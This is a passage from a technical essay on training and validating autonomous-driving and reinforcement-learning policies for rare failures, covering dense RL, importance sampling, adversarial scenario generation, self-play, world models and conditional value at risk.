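Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put this into practice. Their method trains the vehicles surrounding a car under test, so that they cause rare crashes more often while the tester can still estimate the car's normal crash rate. It works as follows:

1. Simulate traffic that behaves like recorded human drivers, except that the vehicle posing the greatest danger makes its most dangerous manoeuvre with a fixed probability of 1 percent at critical moments.
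2. Remove every state in which a crash within about a second is impossible, according to a model of the car under test. If an episode has no critical states, remove all of it.
3. Connect each remaining state directly to the next one, so that the outcome of the episode passes back through critical states only.
4. Train a neural network on these shortened episodes to choose the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre, anywhere from 0.1 to 99.9 percent.
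5. Test the car in the resulting traffic and multiply each crash by its importance weight.

The third step matters most when a crash develops in stages. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes into it. With one decision every tenth of a second, 28 uncritical steps separated the two manoeuvres. After the edit, the manoeuvres are adjacent, so the network can more easily learn that the first set up the second.

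The network's reward is zero if there is no crash and negative if there is one. The penalty is larger for crashes with larger importance weights, because these make the estimated crash rate noisier. If the network collects its own training data, it can avoid the penalty by steering away from crashes that are hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues let the network do this, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by keeping the data-collection probability fixed at 1 percent.

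One experiment compared dense with ordinary deep reinforcement learning by training eight vehicles to cause as many crashes as possible. Both versions used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and received a reward of 20 for a crash and zero otherwise. The dense version discarded 80.5 percent of episodes and 99.3 percent of all steps. It learned to raise the crash rate, while the ordinary version never improved.

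This is good evidence that the filter helps, but the filter uses a model of where crashes can happen, which the ordinary version did not have. An ordinary learner rewarded for getting close to a crash might have done better.

### How much faster the tests became

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated driver models and a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware. The Lincoln drove on two test tracks in Michigan, a highway loop and a small artificial town called Mcity, among vehicles that existed only in the simulator. The table shows how many tests were needed to bring the 90 percent confidence interval within 30 percent of the estimate.

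| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Lincoln on the highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Lincoln at Mcity | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

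The hand-designed test environment of 2021 needed only 23,200 tests for a car with almost the same crash rate as the car in the first row. The two simulations differ in detail, but dense reinforcement learning does not appear faster on a short stretch of highway. Its advantage is that it also works on roundabouts and over whole trips. On the 25-kilometre route, 91 percent of episodes contained a critical state, but the method could still skip 99.76 percent of the steps.

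For the short highway test, the researchers also ran 234 million episodes in ordinary traffic, and the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. At the measured rate, those episodes would have contained about 37 crashes, enough to check the overall crash rate but too few to detect a moderate error in the rate of each type of crash.

The track results are the most dramatic but the least informative about real roads. Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic because even the accelerated test would have taken about 10,000 laps with the full traffic model. The Lincoln also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the test did not measure its ability to see them. In only 156 laps, types of crash that the trained traffic rarely produced would probably not have appeared.

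Most of the evidence for dense reinforcement learning comes from its developers and their collaborators, so outside tests would be useful. An attempt to replicate a different method shows why. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) re-examined a program that used reinforcement learning to look for violations of several safety requirements at once, and found that it did about as well as random testing. One reason was that the program received high rewards for targeting requirements that were almost impossible to violate.

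### Deciding which moments are critical

Feng and colleagues define a state as uncritical if no available action changes its expected outcome. Checking this directly would require knowing the chance of failure after every action, which is hard to learn when the data contain few failures. In practice, a rule or a model has to classify the states instead.

Labeling an ordinary state as critical leaves some noise in training, but missing a critical state means the learner gets no gradient from that danger. A missed state does less harm in a crash-rate test, because the surrounding vehicles behave naturally in that state and a crash can still happen.

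The rule also depends on predicting how the car under test will react. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which builds on dense reinforcement learning, averages the crash predictions of several stand-in driver models and treats a state as critical if the average is above zero, so one model predicting a possible crash is enough to keep the state. The rule still misses any weakness in the car under test that none of the models share.

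Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, learn the rule from data in three stages:

1. A network learns to score critical states above ordinary ones, and the researchers discard every state below a threshold.
2. A classifier sorts the states that remain. One half of it trains on equal numbers of critical and ordinary states, and the other half on their natural proportions.
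3. Dense reinforcement learning adjusts the last layers of the classifier, using only episodes that ended in failure, to make its predicted probabilities more accurate.

The tests used a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker. Ordinary states outnumbered critical ones by about 12,600 to 1 for the lander and 15,600 to 1 for the walker. The first stage alone removed 95 percent of the lander's ordinary states and kept 99.3 percent of its critical ones. The full method correctly identified 99.2 percent of critical states and 99.1 percent of ordinary states for the lander, but only 93.1 percent of critical states and 91.7 percent of ordinary states for the walker.

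If ordinary states are as common in use as they were in the training data, the lander's model gives about 120 false alarms for every critical state it catches, and the walker's about 1,400. These rates are acceptable for thinning out training data, where removing 99 percent of the ordinary states is a large gain, but they would make the models useless for triggering an emergency stop. The walker's model also misses about 7 percent of critical states, so a learner that relied on it could not learn from them.

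The third stage may also exaggerate some risks. The delivery robot crashes on half of its fast icy trips, but if a model trained only on the crashes, every icy trip in its data would end in a crash. The earlier stages include safe episodes, which should limit the error.

Safe outcomes in dangerous situations are also useful for training driving software. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that a team including several developers of dense reinforcement learning now trains the driving software itself on both crashes and near misses. Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, says near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulation and show the car getting through a dangerous situation safely. The team reports a 90 percent improvement in safety performance at Mcity, but the announcement does not give the crash rates behind that figure. Liu also describes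 a "seesaw problem", in which training a car to handle one danger later brings out another.

*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains the surrounding vehicles to produce near misses, using a graded reward that supplies a gradient whether or not the episode ends in a collision. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains a driver against an adversary that distorts the driver's observations, and concentrates both the attacks and the defence on the few moments when an error could cause an accident.

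Temporal-difference learning can also reduce the data needed to predict danger, by estimating the risk in one state from the estimated risk in the next. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that, for systems with a finite number of states, this method can reach the same relative accuracy as direct counting with far less data.

For example, suppose drizzle turns to sleet on 1 trip in 100, and sleet leads to a crash on 1 trip in 100. Estimating the crash rate after drizzle to within 10 percent by counting crashes would take about a million drizzly trips. Measuring the rate of sleet after drizzle and the rate of crashes in sleet, each to the same precision, would take about 10,000 drizzly trips and 10,000 sleety ones. Multiplying the two rates then gives the crash rate after drizzle. This works only if the risk in sleet does not depend on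 how the sleet began.

### Importance sampling during training

Sorting data cannot help a learner whose data contain no critical events, but importance sampling can generate them if the learner trains in a simulator. Suppose half of the delivery robot's 800 trips are icy, split equally between fast and slow driving. The batch then contains about 100 crashes instead of an average of 0.02. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0002, and each trip without ice gets a weight of about 2. The gradient estimate is still −1 on average, but its standard deviation falls from about 9 to 0.12, so almost every update favours driving slowly.

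The objective does not change. If the penalty for a crash is 10,000, the same method gives a precise estimate of +0.125, and the robot learns more reliably to drive fast.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) uses this idea to evaluate a fixed policy, but not to improve it. Its algorithm, REASA, applies to rare events that the agent does not cause, such as a gust of wind or a broken network cable. The user must know which event matters and how often it really occurs, and must be able to change its rate in the simulator. The algorithm requires no other knowledge of how the simulator works.

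REASA starts by making the rare event happen half the time, and corrects each update with an importance weight. It then adjusts the rate to

|T| / (|T| + |U|),

where T is the contribution of the rare event to the expected return and U is the contribution of everything else. For fast driving with a crash cost of 100,000, ice contributes about −5 and the other trips about 10, so the algorithm would settle on drawing ice a third of the time. For slow driving, ice contributes almost nothing, and the rate would fall to the minimum that the user had set.

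On small random problems with a rare-event probability of 1 in 1,000, REASA was almost as accurate as an algorithm that could change every probability in the simulation. Both did better than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though Frank and colleagues gave the ordinary method 2,300 steps for each step of the others. They also evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link fails about once in four years. REASA raised the failure rate in simulation to about once in 54 days and settled quickly on an estimate. The ordinary method's estimates varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

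*FIRE* (2022) extends the approach to choosing actions. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with the same kind of weights and the same rule for adjusting the rate. It applies this method to server failures in edge computing.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removed the need to know in advance which event is dangerous. Its algorithm needs a simulator with adjustable conditions, such as wind or friction, and the real probabilities of those conditions. After each episode, it improves the policy using a policy gradient corrected by the importance weight. It also changes the distribution of conditions to reduce the variance of that gradient, which usually means drawing influential rare events more often. Because a rare event can involve much larger penalties than normal operation, OFFER sets a separate step size for each policy parameter.

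Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on a modified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to build momentum to climb a hill. In 1 percent of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were multiplied by 1,000. An ordinary policy gradient learned to handle the normal episodes, but its average result barely improved because the rare episodes dominated the average. OFFER learned to sample the rare event about 80 percent of the time and did far better overall, although it learned the normal episodes more slowly. It also succeeded when the rare event required two conditions to occur together. On a simulated robot arm, OFFER learned to avoid a wall that was only occasionally within reach, which the ordinary method failed to do.

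An event that occurs in 1 percent of episodes soon appears by chance. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that, under certain assumptions, a poor distribution of conditions slows OFFER down but does not stop it from finding a good policy. The delay can be very long, though, because OFFER has to encounter a harmful event before it can learn to sample it more often. If OFFER began with the natural frequency of ice, the delivery robot would make about 20,000 fast trips on average before its first crash. REASA avoids this delay by making the rare event common from the start, but it can do so only because the user has already specified the event.

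## Training on generated dangerous scenarios

REASA and OFFER make rare events common in training, then use importance weights to keep the objective the same. The driving experiments below leave out the weights. Engineers generate dangerous situations in simulation, train the car on them far more often than they occur on the road, and then check whether it fails less often. Most of these experiments measure something easier than the failure probability under the nominal distribution, which is the result that matters.

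### What changes without the weights

If training draws situations from Q instead of the nominal distribution P, the learner maximises

Σ Q(x)R(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × R(x),

where R(x) is the average return in situation x. A situation that is a thousand times more common in training than on the road therefore counts a thousand times as much.

Suppose the delivery robot cannot see ice, a crash loses 10,000 points, and half of its training trips are icy. Driving fast then averages 10 − 10,000/4, or −2,490, while driving slowly still earns 9, so the robot learns to drive slowly everywhere. On the real route, driving fast would have averaged 9.5, so driving slowly loses half a point per trip by the operator's own scoring. Training on this many icy trips has the same effect as raising the crash penalty from 10,000 to 50 million points. Ice on only 3 in 10,000 training trips would also have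 made the robot drive slowly.

Training without weights therefore supplies the missing data but also changes the objective. An operator who thinks the average puts too little emphasis on crashes may welcome this, but the amount of added emphasis then depends on how many icy trips the engineers happened to generate.

A robot that can see ice avoids the problem, at least in principle. Its best policy is to drive slowly on ice and fast elsewhere, however common ice is in training. A robot learns needless caution when the danger becomes visible too late. For example, a car in the next lane might cut in front of a truck in 1 out of 1,000 real encounters, but in half of the training encounters. Before the car moves, nothing shows whether it will cut in, so the truck may learn to hang back from every car in the next lane.

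Engineers usually limit this effect by mixing ordinary driving into the training data. They can also penalise the new policy for departing from the old one.

### Edited driving logs

Learned driving software usually starts by imitating recorded human drivers, who seldom get into emergencies. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added reinforcement learning to make imitation more robust in challenging scenarios. *World Engine* (2026) also generates new versions of the scenarios. It works as follows:

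1. Train a driving policy by imitation, then run it on recorded scenes and flag those in which its planned path hits something or leaves the road.
2. Rebuild each flagged scene as a three-dimensional model that can produce camera images from new positions.
3. Use a diffusion model to vary the traffic, for example by giving a nearby vehicle a destination close to the car's own.
4. Let the policy drive in these scenes, and train it by reinforcement learning on the moments when it fails or nearly fails.

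The last step maximises the return minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one. A larger λ keeps the car's driving closer to the original.

The researchers applied this to nuPlan, a public collection of driving records. They flagged 5,340 scenes in a training set of about 50,000 and generated 31,508 frames from them. They tested the car on 288 other scenes in which baseline policies were likely to fail. Each scene ran for four seconds, and the car succeeded if it neither collided nor left the road. Its success rate rose from 73.66 to 88.89 percent, so failures fell from about 76 to 32.

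Scenes chosen because a baseline fails in them can make any new policy look better, since some failures were bad luck. This probably doesn't explain the improvement in the table, because further training on ordinary recordings did not raise the success rate. All scores are out of 100. The progress score reflects how far the car advances along its route, and the last column gives scores for planned paths in ordinary scenes.

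| Further training | Success, rare scenes | Progress, rare scenes | Planning score, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 85.6 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6 | 51.0 | 87.7 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4 | 51.9 | 88.5 |
| Fixed replays of generated scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| Driving in the rebuilt scenes | 78.0 | 56.7 | 88.5 |
| Driving in the rebuilt scenes with varied traffic | 88.9 | 47.7 | 89.0 |

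With the fixed replays, the car succeeded nearly as often as with the full method, but it made much less progress and planned worse in ordinary scenes. Varying the traffic raised the car's success rate by 11 points but lowered its progress by 9 points, which left it about as quick as it was originally.

The full method outperformed a policy trained on twice as many recordings. The researchers estimate that recordings alone would need to increase at least tenfold to match it, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

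### Adversaries that adapt to the driver

A car learns less from a fixed set of scenarios as it gets better at handling them, so CAT (closed-loop adversarial training, 2023) generates new adversarial scenarios during training. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version.

The program first simulates a scene with the current driver and calculates how soon each pair of vehicles would collide. It picks the vehicles that appear most often in the riskiest groups, and a language model rejects implausible attackers, such as parked cars. A diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic generates new movements. The program steers only the chosen vehicles towards a collision, with a penalty for straying from normal traffic. The driver trains on the results, and the cycle repeats with stronger attacks.

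Guo and colleagues used this to improve a rule-based planner that follows lanes. On the scenes used for tuning, its failures fell by 100 percent under mild attacks and 43 percent under stronger ones. On separate test scenes they fell by 30 to 37.5 percent, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the tuning scenes. The test scenes also contained attacks from the same generator, so the experiment did not measure failures in normal traffic. The planner's average acceleration dropped sharply in the test scenes, which Guo and colleagues interpret as more conservative driving in unfamiliar places.

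An adaptive attacker can find different weaknesses in different planners. Under the same level of attack, the lane-following planner collided in 51 percent of runs, most often from the side, with an average impact speed of about 2 metres per second. A partly learned planner called BITS collided in only 26 percent of runs, but at almost 20 metres per second. Training that only reduced the number of collisions could miss the more dangerous high-speed ones.

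### Self-play

In self-play, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself, so nobody has to design the dangerous situations. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy this way at Apple, without any human driving data. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one neural network controlled every road user.

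Every road user received its own destination and mix of rewards for arriving, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules. Some therefore drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against traffic. A driver could not see the others' rewards, so it had to learn to cope with all these driving styles. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors. Because most of this driving was uneventful, the program discarded up to 80 percent of the samples, keeping those in which an action was noticeably better or worse than expected.

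The policy beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks, including two based on recordings of real traffic. On one benchmark, Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged only five collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated driver swerved into the car or the scene began with vehicles already overlapping.

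In its own simulator, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. Every other driver in that test was a copy of the policy, all the drivers were set to prioritise safety, and the random noise was reduced. In Waymax, the five avoidable collisions occurred in roughly 100 to 170 hours of driving, or about one every 20 to 34 hours, if each scenario lasted between 8 and 14 seconds. The comparison is rough, because errors in the recordings and odd behaviour by simulated drivers contributed to those collisions. But the two rates differ by a factor of several thousand, so the 17.5-year figure reveals little about how safely the policy would drive among other people.

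Later work gives the approach some support. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that another policy trained only by self-play outscored the dedicated planners that led a nuPlan benchmark. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a project that aims to put such a policy on the road in Tartu, Estonia, but the project's models did not match Gigaflow's performance.

A policy trained only with copies of itself may also drive as if everyone else behaves as it does. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because such a policy may not coordinate safely with people. A little human data seems to help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 29 percent of tests with simulated traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human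 driving data reduced this to 17 percent, though adding three hours reduced it only to 22 percent.

### Generative world models

A generative world model, which learns to produce sensor data in response to a car's actions, can create scenes that no car has recorded, unlike methods that rebuild scenes from recordings. In February 2026, Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to generate lidar data (laser distance measurements) as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, moving the other road users or choosing a different path for the car.

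The announcement includes simulated drives past a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way, and along a flooded street. These show that the model can produce varied and convincing scenes. Waymo also says the model stays realistic when the car leaves the recorded route, where rebuilt scenes tend to break down.

The announcement contains no measurements of that realism, such as how often the car makes the same decision in a generated scene as in the real one. A video of a snowy bridge can look convincing even if the simulated tyres don't grip as real ones would. The announcement also gives no failure rates from before and after Waymo began using the model. Waymo describes the scenes as preparation for its driving software and as a tougher safety benchmark, but does not say whether the software trains on them.

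World models also have trouble with rare events. *M4World* (2026) reports that many of the rare objects its users want to simulate appear in fewer than five clips, and that general training does not guarantee that the model can place them reliably. The paper fine-tunes the model separately for each rare case, on an equal mixture of rare and ordinary clips.

A car's own dangerous driving may be harder to simulate than an unusual obstacle such as an elephant. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues) points out that world models trained only on expert driving struggle to represent hazardous actions. A model that has rarely seen a car brake too late may generate a safe outcome when one does, and a policy trained in that simulation could learn that braking late is harmless.

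### From generated scenarios to real failures

The argument that this training reduces real failures has four premises: the generated scenarios resemble real ones, they cover the ways the car actually fails, the lessons transfer from simulation to the road, and ordinary driving does not get worse.

Many generated scenarios resemble real crashes only loosely. A car trained against attackers that keep accelerating, which Peng and colleagues criticise, may learn to swerve when slowing down would have been enough. World Engine starts from real recordings, but its images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, and its simulated pedestrians and cyclists are less faithful than its vehicles.

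Training can still help when its scenarios don't closely resemble those the policy later faces. Gigaflow's policy had never encountered a human driver and still did well in recorded traffic. Zeng and colleagues trained a planner on attacks generated from written descriptions, and it then failed less often in scenarios from a different generator, so it had not just learned the quirks of the first. But both generators produced the same two kinds of danger, cars cutting in and cars braking ahead.

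The weaker premise is that the generated scenarios cover the failures that matter. World Engine can find only failures that its recordings reveal, and it checks only for collisions and road departures. It would miss a car driving past a stopped school bus unless engineers had thought to add a rule against it. Adversaries have the same limit because they also depend on a definition of failure.

Self-play depends less on recorded failures, but it still needs varied environments. In the experiments on adding a small amount of human data, policies trained without it caused collisions in 43 percent of tests after training on 10 maps, 5.8 percent after 1,000, and 3.2 percent after 10,000. The rate was 3.8 percent after 50,000 maps, a difference from the 10,000-map result that could be due to chance. More maps of the same kind had apparently stopped helping. A world model could add situations missing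 from both recordings and maps, although engineers would still have to decide which situations to generate.

### Transfer to other simulators and to the road

A policy can improve in its training simulator by learning that simulator's peculiarities, so testing it in a different simulator is a useful check. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, ran this check on two planners that drive from camera images. They inserted a vehicle on a collision course into reconstructions of real scenes and calculated a path that would avoid it. Each planner then trained on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes.

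The test consisted of 2,000 runs in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that uses different rendering software from the training simulator. One planner, SparseDrive, collided in 52.7 percent of runs before training and 28.2 percent afterwards. The other planner, UniAD, had a collision rate that only fell from 66.7 to 65.2 percent, and its frontal collisions increased. Yet UniAD had appeared to learn very well when tested on new scenarios from the training simulator, where the average distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the recommended one fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0.

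Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive benefited because they had added evasive manoeuvres to the list of paths it could choose from. Without the training, the longer list raised its collision rate to 57 percent, so the training was essential. SparseDrive did best after two rounds of training and then got worse. The researchers reported the version from its best round, which may slightly overstate the benefit.

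The most direct evidence about real roads comes from World Engine's tests on Huawei's driving system, which more than a million vehicles use. The researchers first trained a policy on about 80,000 hours of driving, then trained it further on 1 million generated clips and 5 million ordinary ones. In simulations on the car's own computer, collisions fell by 45.5 percent across 643 rare cut-in scenarios. In another set of 1,206 rare interactions, collisions fell by 24.1 percent at intersections and by 15.8 percent with pedestrians and cyclists. The 45.5 percent reduction could mean a fall from 11 collisions to 6, which would be weak evidence.

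The researchers then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The original policy needed one safety intervention, when it failed to slow for a merging car, and the improved policy needed none. If the two were equally safe, a single intervention would have been equally likely with either. By the rule of three, 200 kilometres without an intervention shows only that interventions occur less than about once every 67 kilometres. The drive shows that the improved policy works in a real car, but not that it is safer than the original in one.

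Waymo's crash record covers far more driving, and the company says its software has driven billions of simulated miles. The record cannot separate the effect of generated scenarios from that of better sensors, more real driving or other changes. Gigaflow has no road results because its policy receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly. *Argus* (2026) extends self-play to camera images and tests it in reconstructions of real scenes.

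### The cost to ordinary driving

Zeng and colleagues measured over-caution by testing their planner on dangerous scenarios and on the same scenes without the attack. One in nine of its training samples came from the generated scenarios, and the rest came from its original data. Each generated scenario included an example response for the planner to copy, which in some versions kept a gap of at least 1.5 seconds to the attacker. The table gives progress as a share of the distance that the recorded driver covered.

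| New training scenes | Failures, with attack | Failures, without attack | Change in progress, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | n/a |
| Scenes without attacks | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Generated attacks | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Generated attacks, 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |
| The same, with harder braking scenarios | 24.2% | 1.8% | −4.2 points |
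| Attacks from a competing generator, 1.5-second gap | 21.7% | 1.6% | −4.5 points |

Most of the attacks were the same with and without the 1.5-second rule, so the larger improvement came from showing the planner a more cautious response. The planner trained with the competing generator failed least and lost the most progress. In that generator's examples, the car kept its distance from the start, before any attack was visible, and planners that copied them slowed down in advance. (The first row looks somewhat worse than it should, because Zeng and colleagues chose the test scenarios partly from that planner's failures.)

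Some of this caution was useful, since failures also fell in the scenes without attacks. The caution also doesn't seem to have carried over to ordinary driving. On 60 separate recordings of ordinary driving, every planner's progress was within 1 point of the original's, and the failure rate was unchanged. The planner may have learned to hang back only where a cut-in or sudden braking looked possible.

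Training had different side effects on other planners. After training on CriticalScenes, SparseDrive's planned position three seconds ahead in ordinary scenes was on average 1.62 metres from the human driver's, up from 0.95. The training therefore changed its behaviour outside emergencies, though this is not necessarily less safe, because a car can drive well without copying a person. In World Engine, repeated rounds of training tended to destabilise the small nuPlan policy, probably because it lacked the capacity to learn new corrections without disrupting old skills.

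A small loss of safety in ordinary driving can cancel a large gain in rare situations. Suppose dangerous situations make up 1 drive in 1,000, and training cuts the failure rate in them from 26 to 11 percent, about the improvement that World Engine achieved. This lowers p by 1.5 in 10,000. If the failure rate on the other 999 in 1,000 drives rose by the same amount, the benefit would disappear. Yet a test of 10,000 ordinary drives would contain only one or two extra failures.

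Huawei's results are encouraging on this point. Across 10,986 common scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 percent and collisions with stationary ones by 20 percent. But these scenarios were all eventful, so the results do not rule out a small increase in failures during the uneventful driving that makes up most trips.

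## What conditional value at risk measures

Extra icy trips in training make the delivery robot more cautious, but by an arbitrary amount. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. The operator controls the emphasis on these episodes directly by setting α, the risk level.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR), a related measure from finance, is the return at the edge of the worst fraction. More exactly, VaR at level α is the highest value v for which no more than a fraction α of episodes return less than v. CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α:

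CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_u du.

This is the same as lining up all episodes from worst to best and averaging the first fraction α of them.

Suppose a crash costs the robot 10,000, so a fast trip that ends in a crash returns −9,990. Crashes happen on 1 fast trip in 20,000, which means they make up only 1 in 200 of the worst 1 percent of trips. The other 199 return 10. At a risk level of 1 percent, the CVaR of fast driving is therefore

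0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × (−9,990) = −40.

Slow driving always returns 9, so its CVaR is 9 and it is the better choice. The VaR of fast driving at the same level is 10 no matter how bad a crash is, because far fewer than 1 percent of trips return less than 10.

For any risk level α of at least 0.005 percent, the CVaR of fast driving is 10 − 0.5/α. At 50 percent this is 9, the same as for slow driving, and at higher levels fast driving has the higher CVaR. At 100 percent, CVaR equals the mean, which is 9.5 for fast driving.

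In general, CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it, as Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) explain in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*. Many descriptions instead call it the average of all returns at or below VaR. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that this is correct only if the probability of a return exactly equal to VaR is zero. Here nearly all the probability is at VaR, so averaging those returns gives 9.5 instead of −40.

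### The optimisation formula

CVaR looks awkward to optimise, because a learner that changes its policy also changes which episodes are the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this problem for investment portfolios. For returns, their formula is

CVaR_α = max over y of { y − (1/α) × E[(y − R)⁺] }.

R is the return, y is a target, and (y − R)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below the target (zero if it doesn't). For fast driving at a risk level of 1 percent, a target of 9 gives about −41, a target of 10 gives −40, and a target of 11 gives −139. The maximum is at 10, which is the VaR.

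For a fixed target, the formula contains only an ordinary average, so standard methods can estimate and improve it. An optimiser can search for the best decision and the best target together, without first working out which outcomes belong to the tail, and the search also yields VaR. For portfolios with a finite list of scenarios, the calculation often reduces to linear programming, which can handle very large problems.

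### Other criteria on the same route

The table applies CVaR and several alternatives to the two speeds. The limits in the two caps and the values of β are illustrative.

| Criterion | Fast | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 9.5 | 9 | fast |
| VaR at 1 percent | 10 | 9 | fast |
| CVaR at 1 percent | −40 | 9 | slow |
| Worst case | −9,990 | 9 | slow |
| Crash probability, at most 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | slow |
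| Average crash cost, at most 0.1 per trip | 0.5 | 0 | slow |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.0001 | 9.14 | 9 | fast |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.0002 | 8.40 | 9 | slow |

The worst case does not depend on how likely it is. A worst-case criterion would rule out fast driving even if the robot crashed once in a billion trips, whereas CVaR at 1 percent would allow it at that crash rate.

A cap on the failure probability ignores how severe each failure is, so it treats a scratched bumper like a fire if both count as failures. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) depends on the size of the loss, so at 1 percent it would favour fast driving if a crash caused a loss of less than 200.

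Constrained reinforcement learning usually maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a cap. One crash costing 10,000 adds as much to that average as a hundred scrapes costing 100 each. When every crash costs the same, as here, capping the average cost is equivalent to capping the failure probability. A robot that can mix its speeds would meet both caps in the table by driving fast on one trip in five. Under CVaR at 1 percent, driving slowly on every trip is still best. An operator can also combine the approaches by maximising the mean subject to a cap on CVaR, a problem that Krokhmal and colleagues study.

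Exponential utility scores a policy by

−(1/β) × ln E[exp(−βR)],

where a larger β means more caution. Its weight on a loss grows exponentially with the size of the loss, so the score can change abruptly. If a crash cost 100,000 instead of 10,000, the CVaR of fast driving would fall from −40 to −490, while its exponential utility with β at 0.0001 would fall from 9.14 to about −7,400.

### Coherence

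A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four rules, given here for returns:

- **Monotonicity:** if one policy returns at least as much as another in every circumstance, its score is no lower.
- **Cash invariance:** adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every return doubles the score.
- **Sub-additivity:** the score of two activities together is at least the sum of their separate scores. (The name comes from the version for losses, where the inequality is reversed.)

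CVaR satisfies all four. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) notes that VaR does not satisfy the last. Suppose two robots each crash on 0.6 percent of trips, independently, and a crash lowers the return by 10,000. At a risk level of 1 percent, each robot has a VaR of 10. But the chance that at least one of them crashes is about 1.2 percent, so the VaR of their combined return is −9,980. An operator who approved each robot on its own VaR would miss this risk. The CVaR is −5,990 for each robot and −10,016 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −11,980.

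Exponential utility fails positive homogeneity, so if the operator recorded returns in pence instead of pounds and left β unchanged, the robot might switch from fast to slow driving. CVaR satisfies all four rules of coherence, but so do the mean and the worst case.

### CVaR as a bounded worst case

Chow and colleagues proved that CVaR at risk level 1/η equals the worst average return that an adversary can cause by changing the probability of each step in an episode. The adversary may multiply each probability by a factor, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1 and the product of the factors along any episode is at most η.

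A risk level of 1 percent corresponds to η = 100. The robot crashes only if it meets ice and then loses its grip. The adversary can make ice 100 times as common, or make ice 50 times as common and loss of grip twice as likely, which makes it certain. Either way, the crash probability rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, and fast driving averages

10 − 10,000/200 = −40.

The risk level therefore also sets how far the operator allows the true crash probability to exceed the estimate. At 1 percent, the operator allows for a probability up to 100 times the estimate. This would cover a move to the town where ice appears on 1 trip in 100, since fast driving there would actually average −40. The tie at 50 percent means that fast driving is better on average until crashes become twice as common as estimated.

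### What CVaR cannot learn from crash-free trips

The adversary can only multiply probabilities, so the reweighting affects only events whose probability is above zero, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. Crashes have an estimated probability of zero in the robot's 1,000 crash-free trips, so the estimated CVaR is 10 at every risk level, the same as the mean.

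If one of the 1,000 trips had ended in a crash, the CVaR estimate at 1 percent would be −990, also far from the true value of −40. Estimating CVaR to within about 5 takes roughly 2 million trips, the same number needed to estimate p to within 10 percent.

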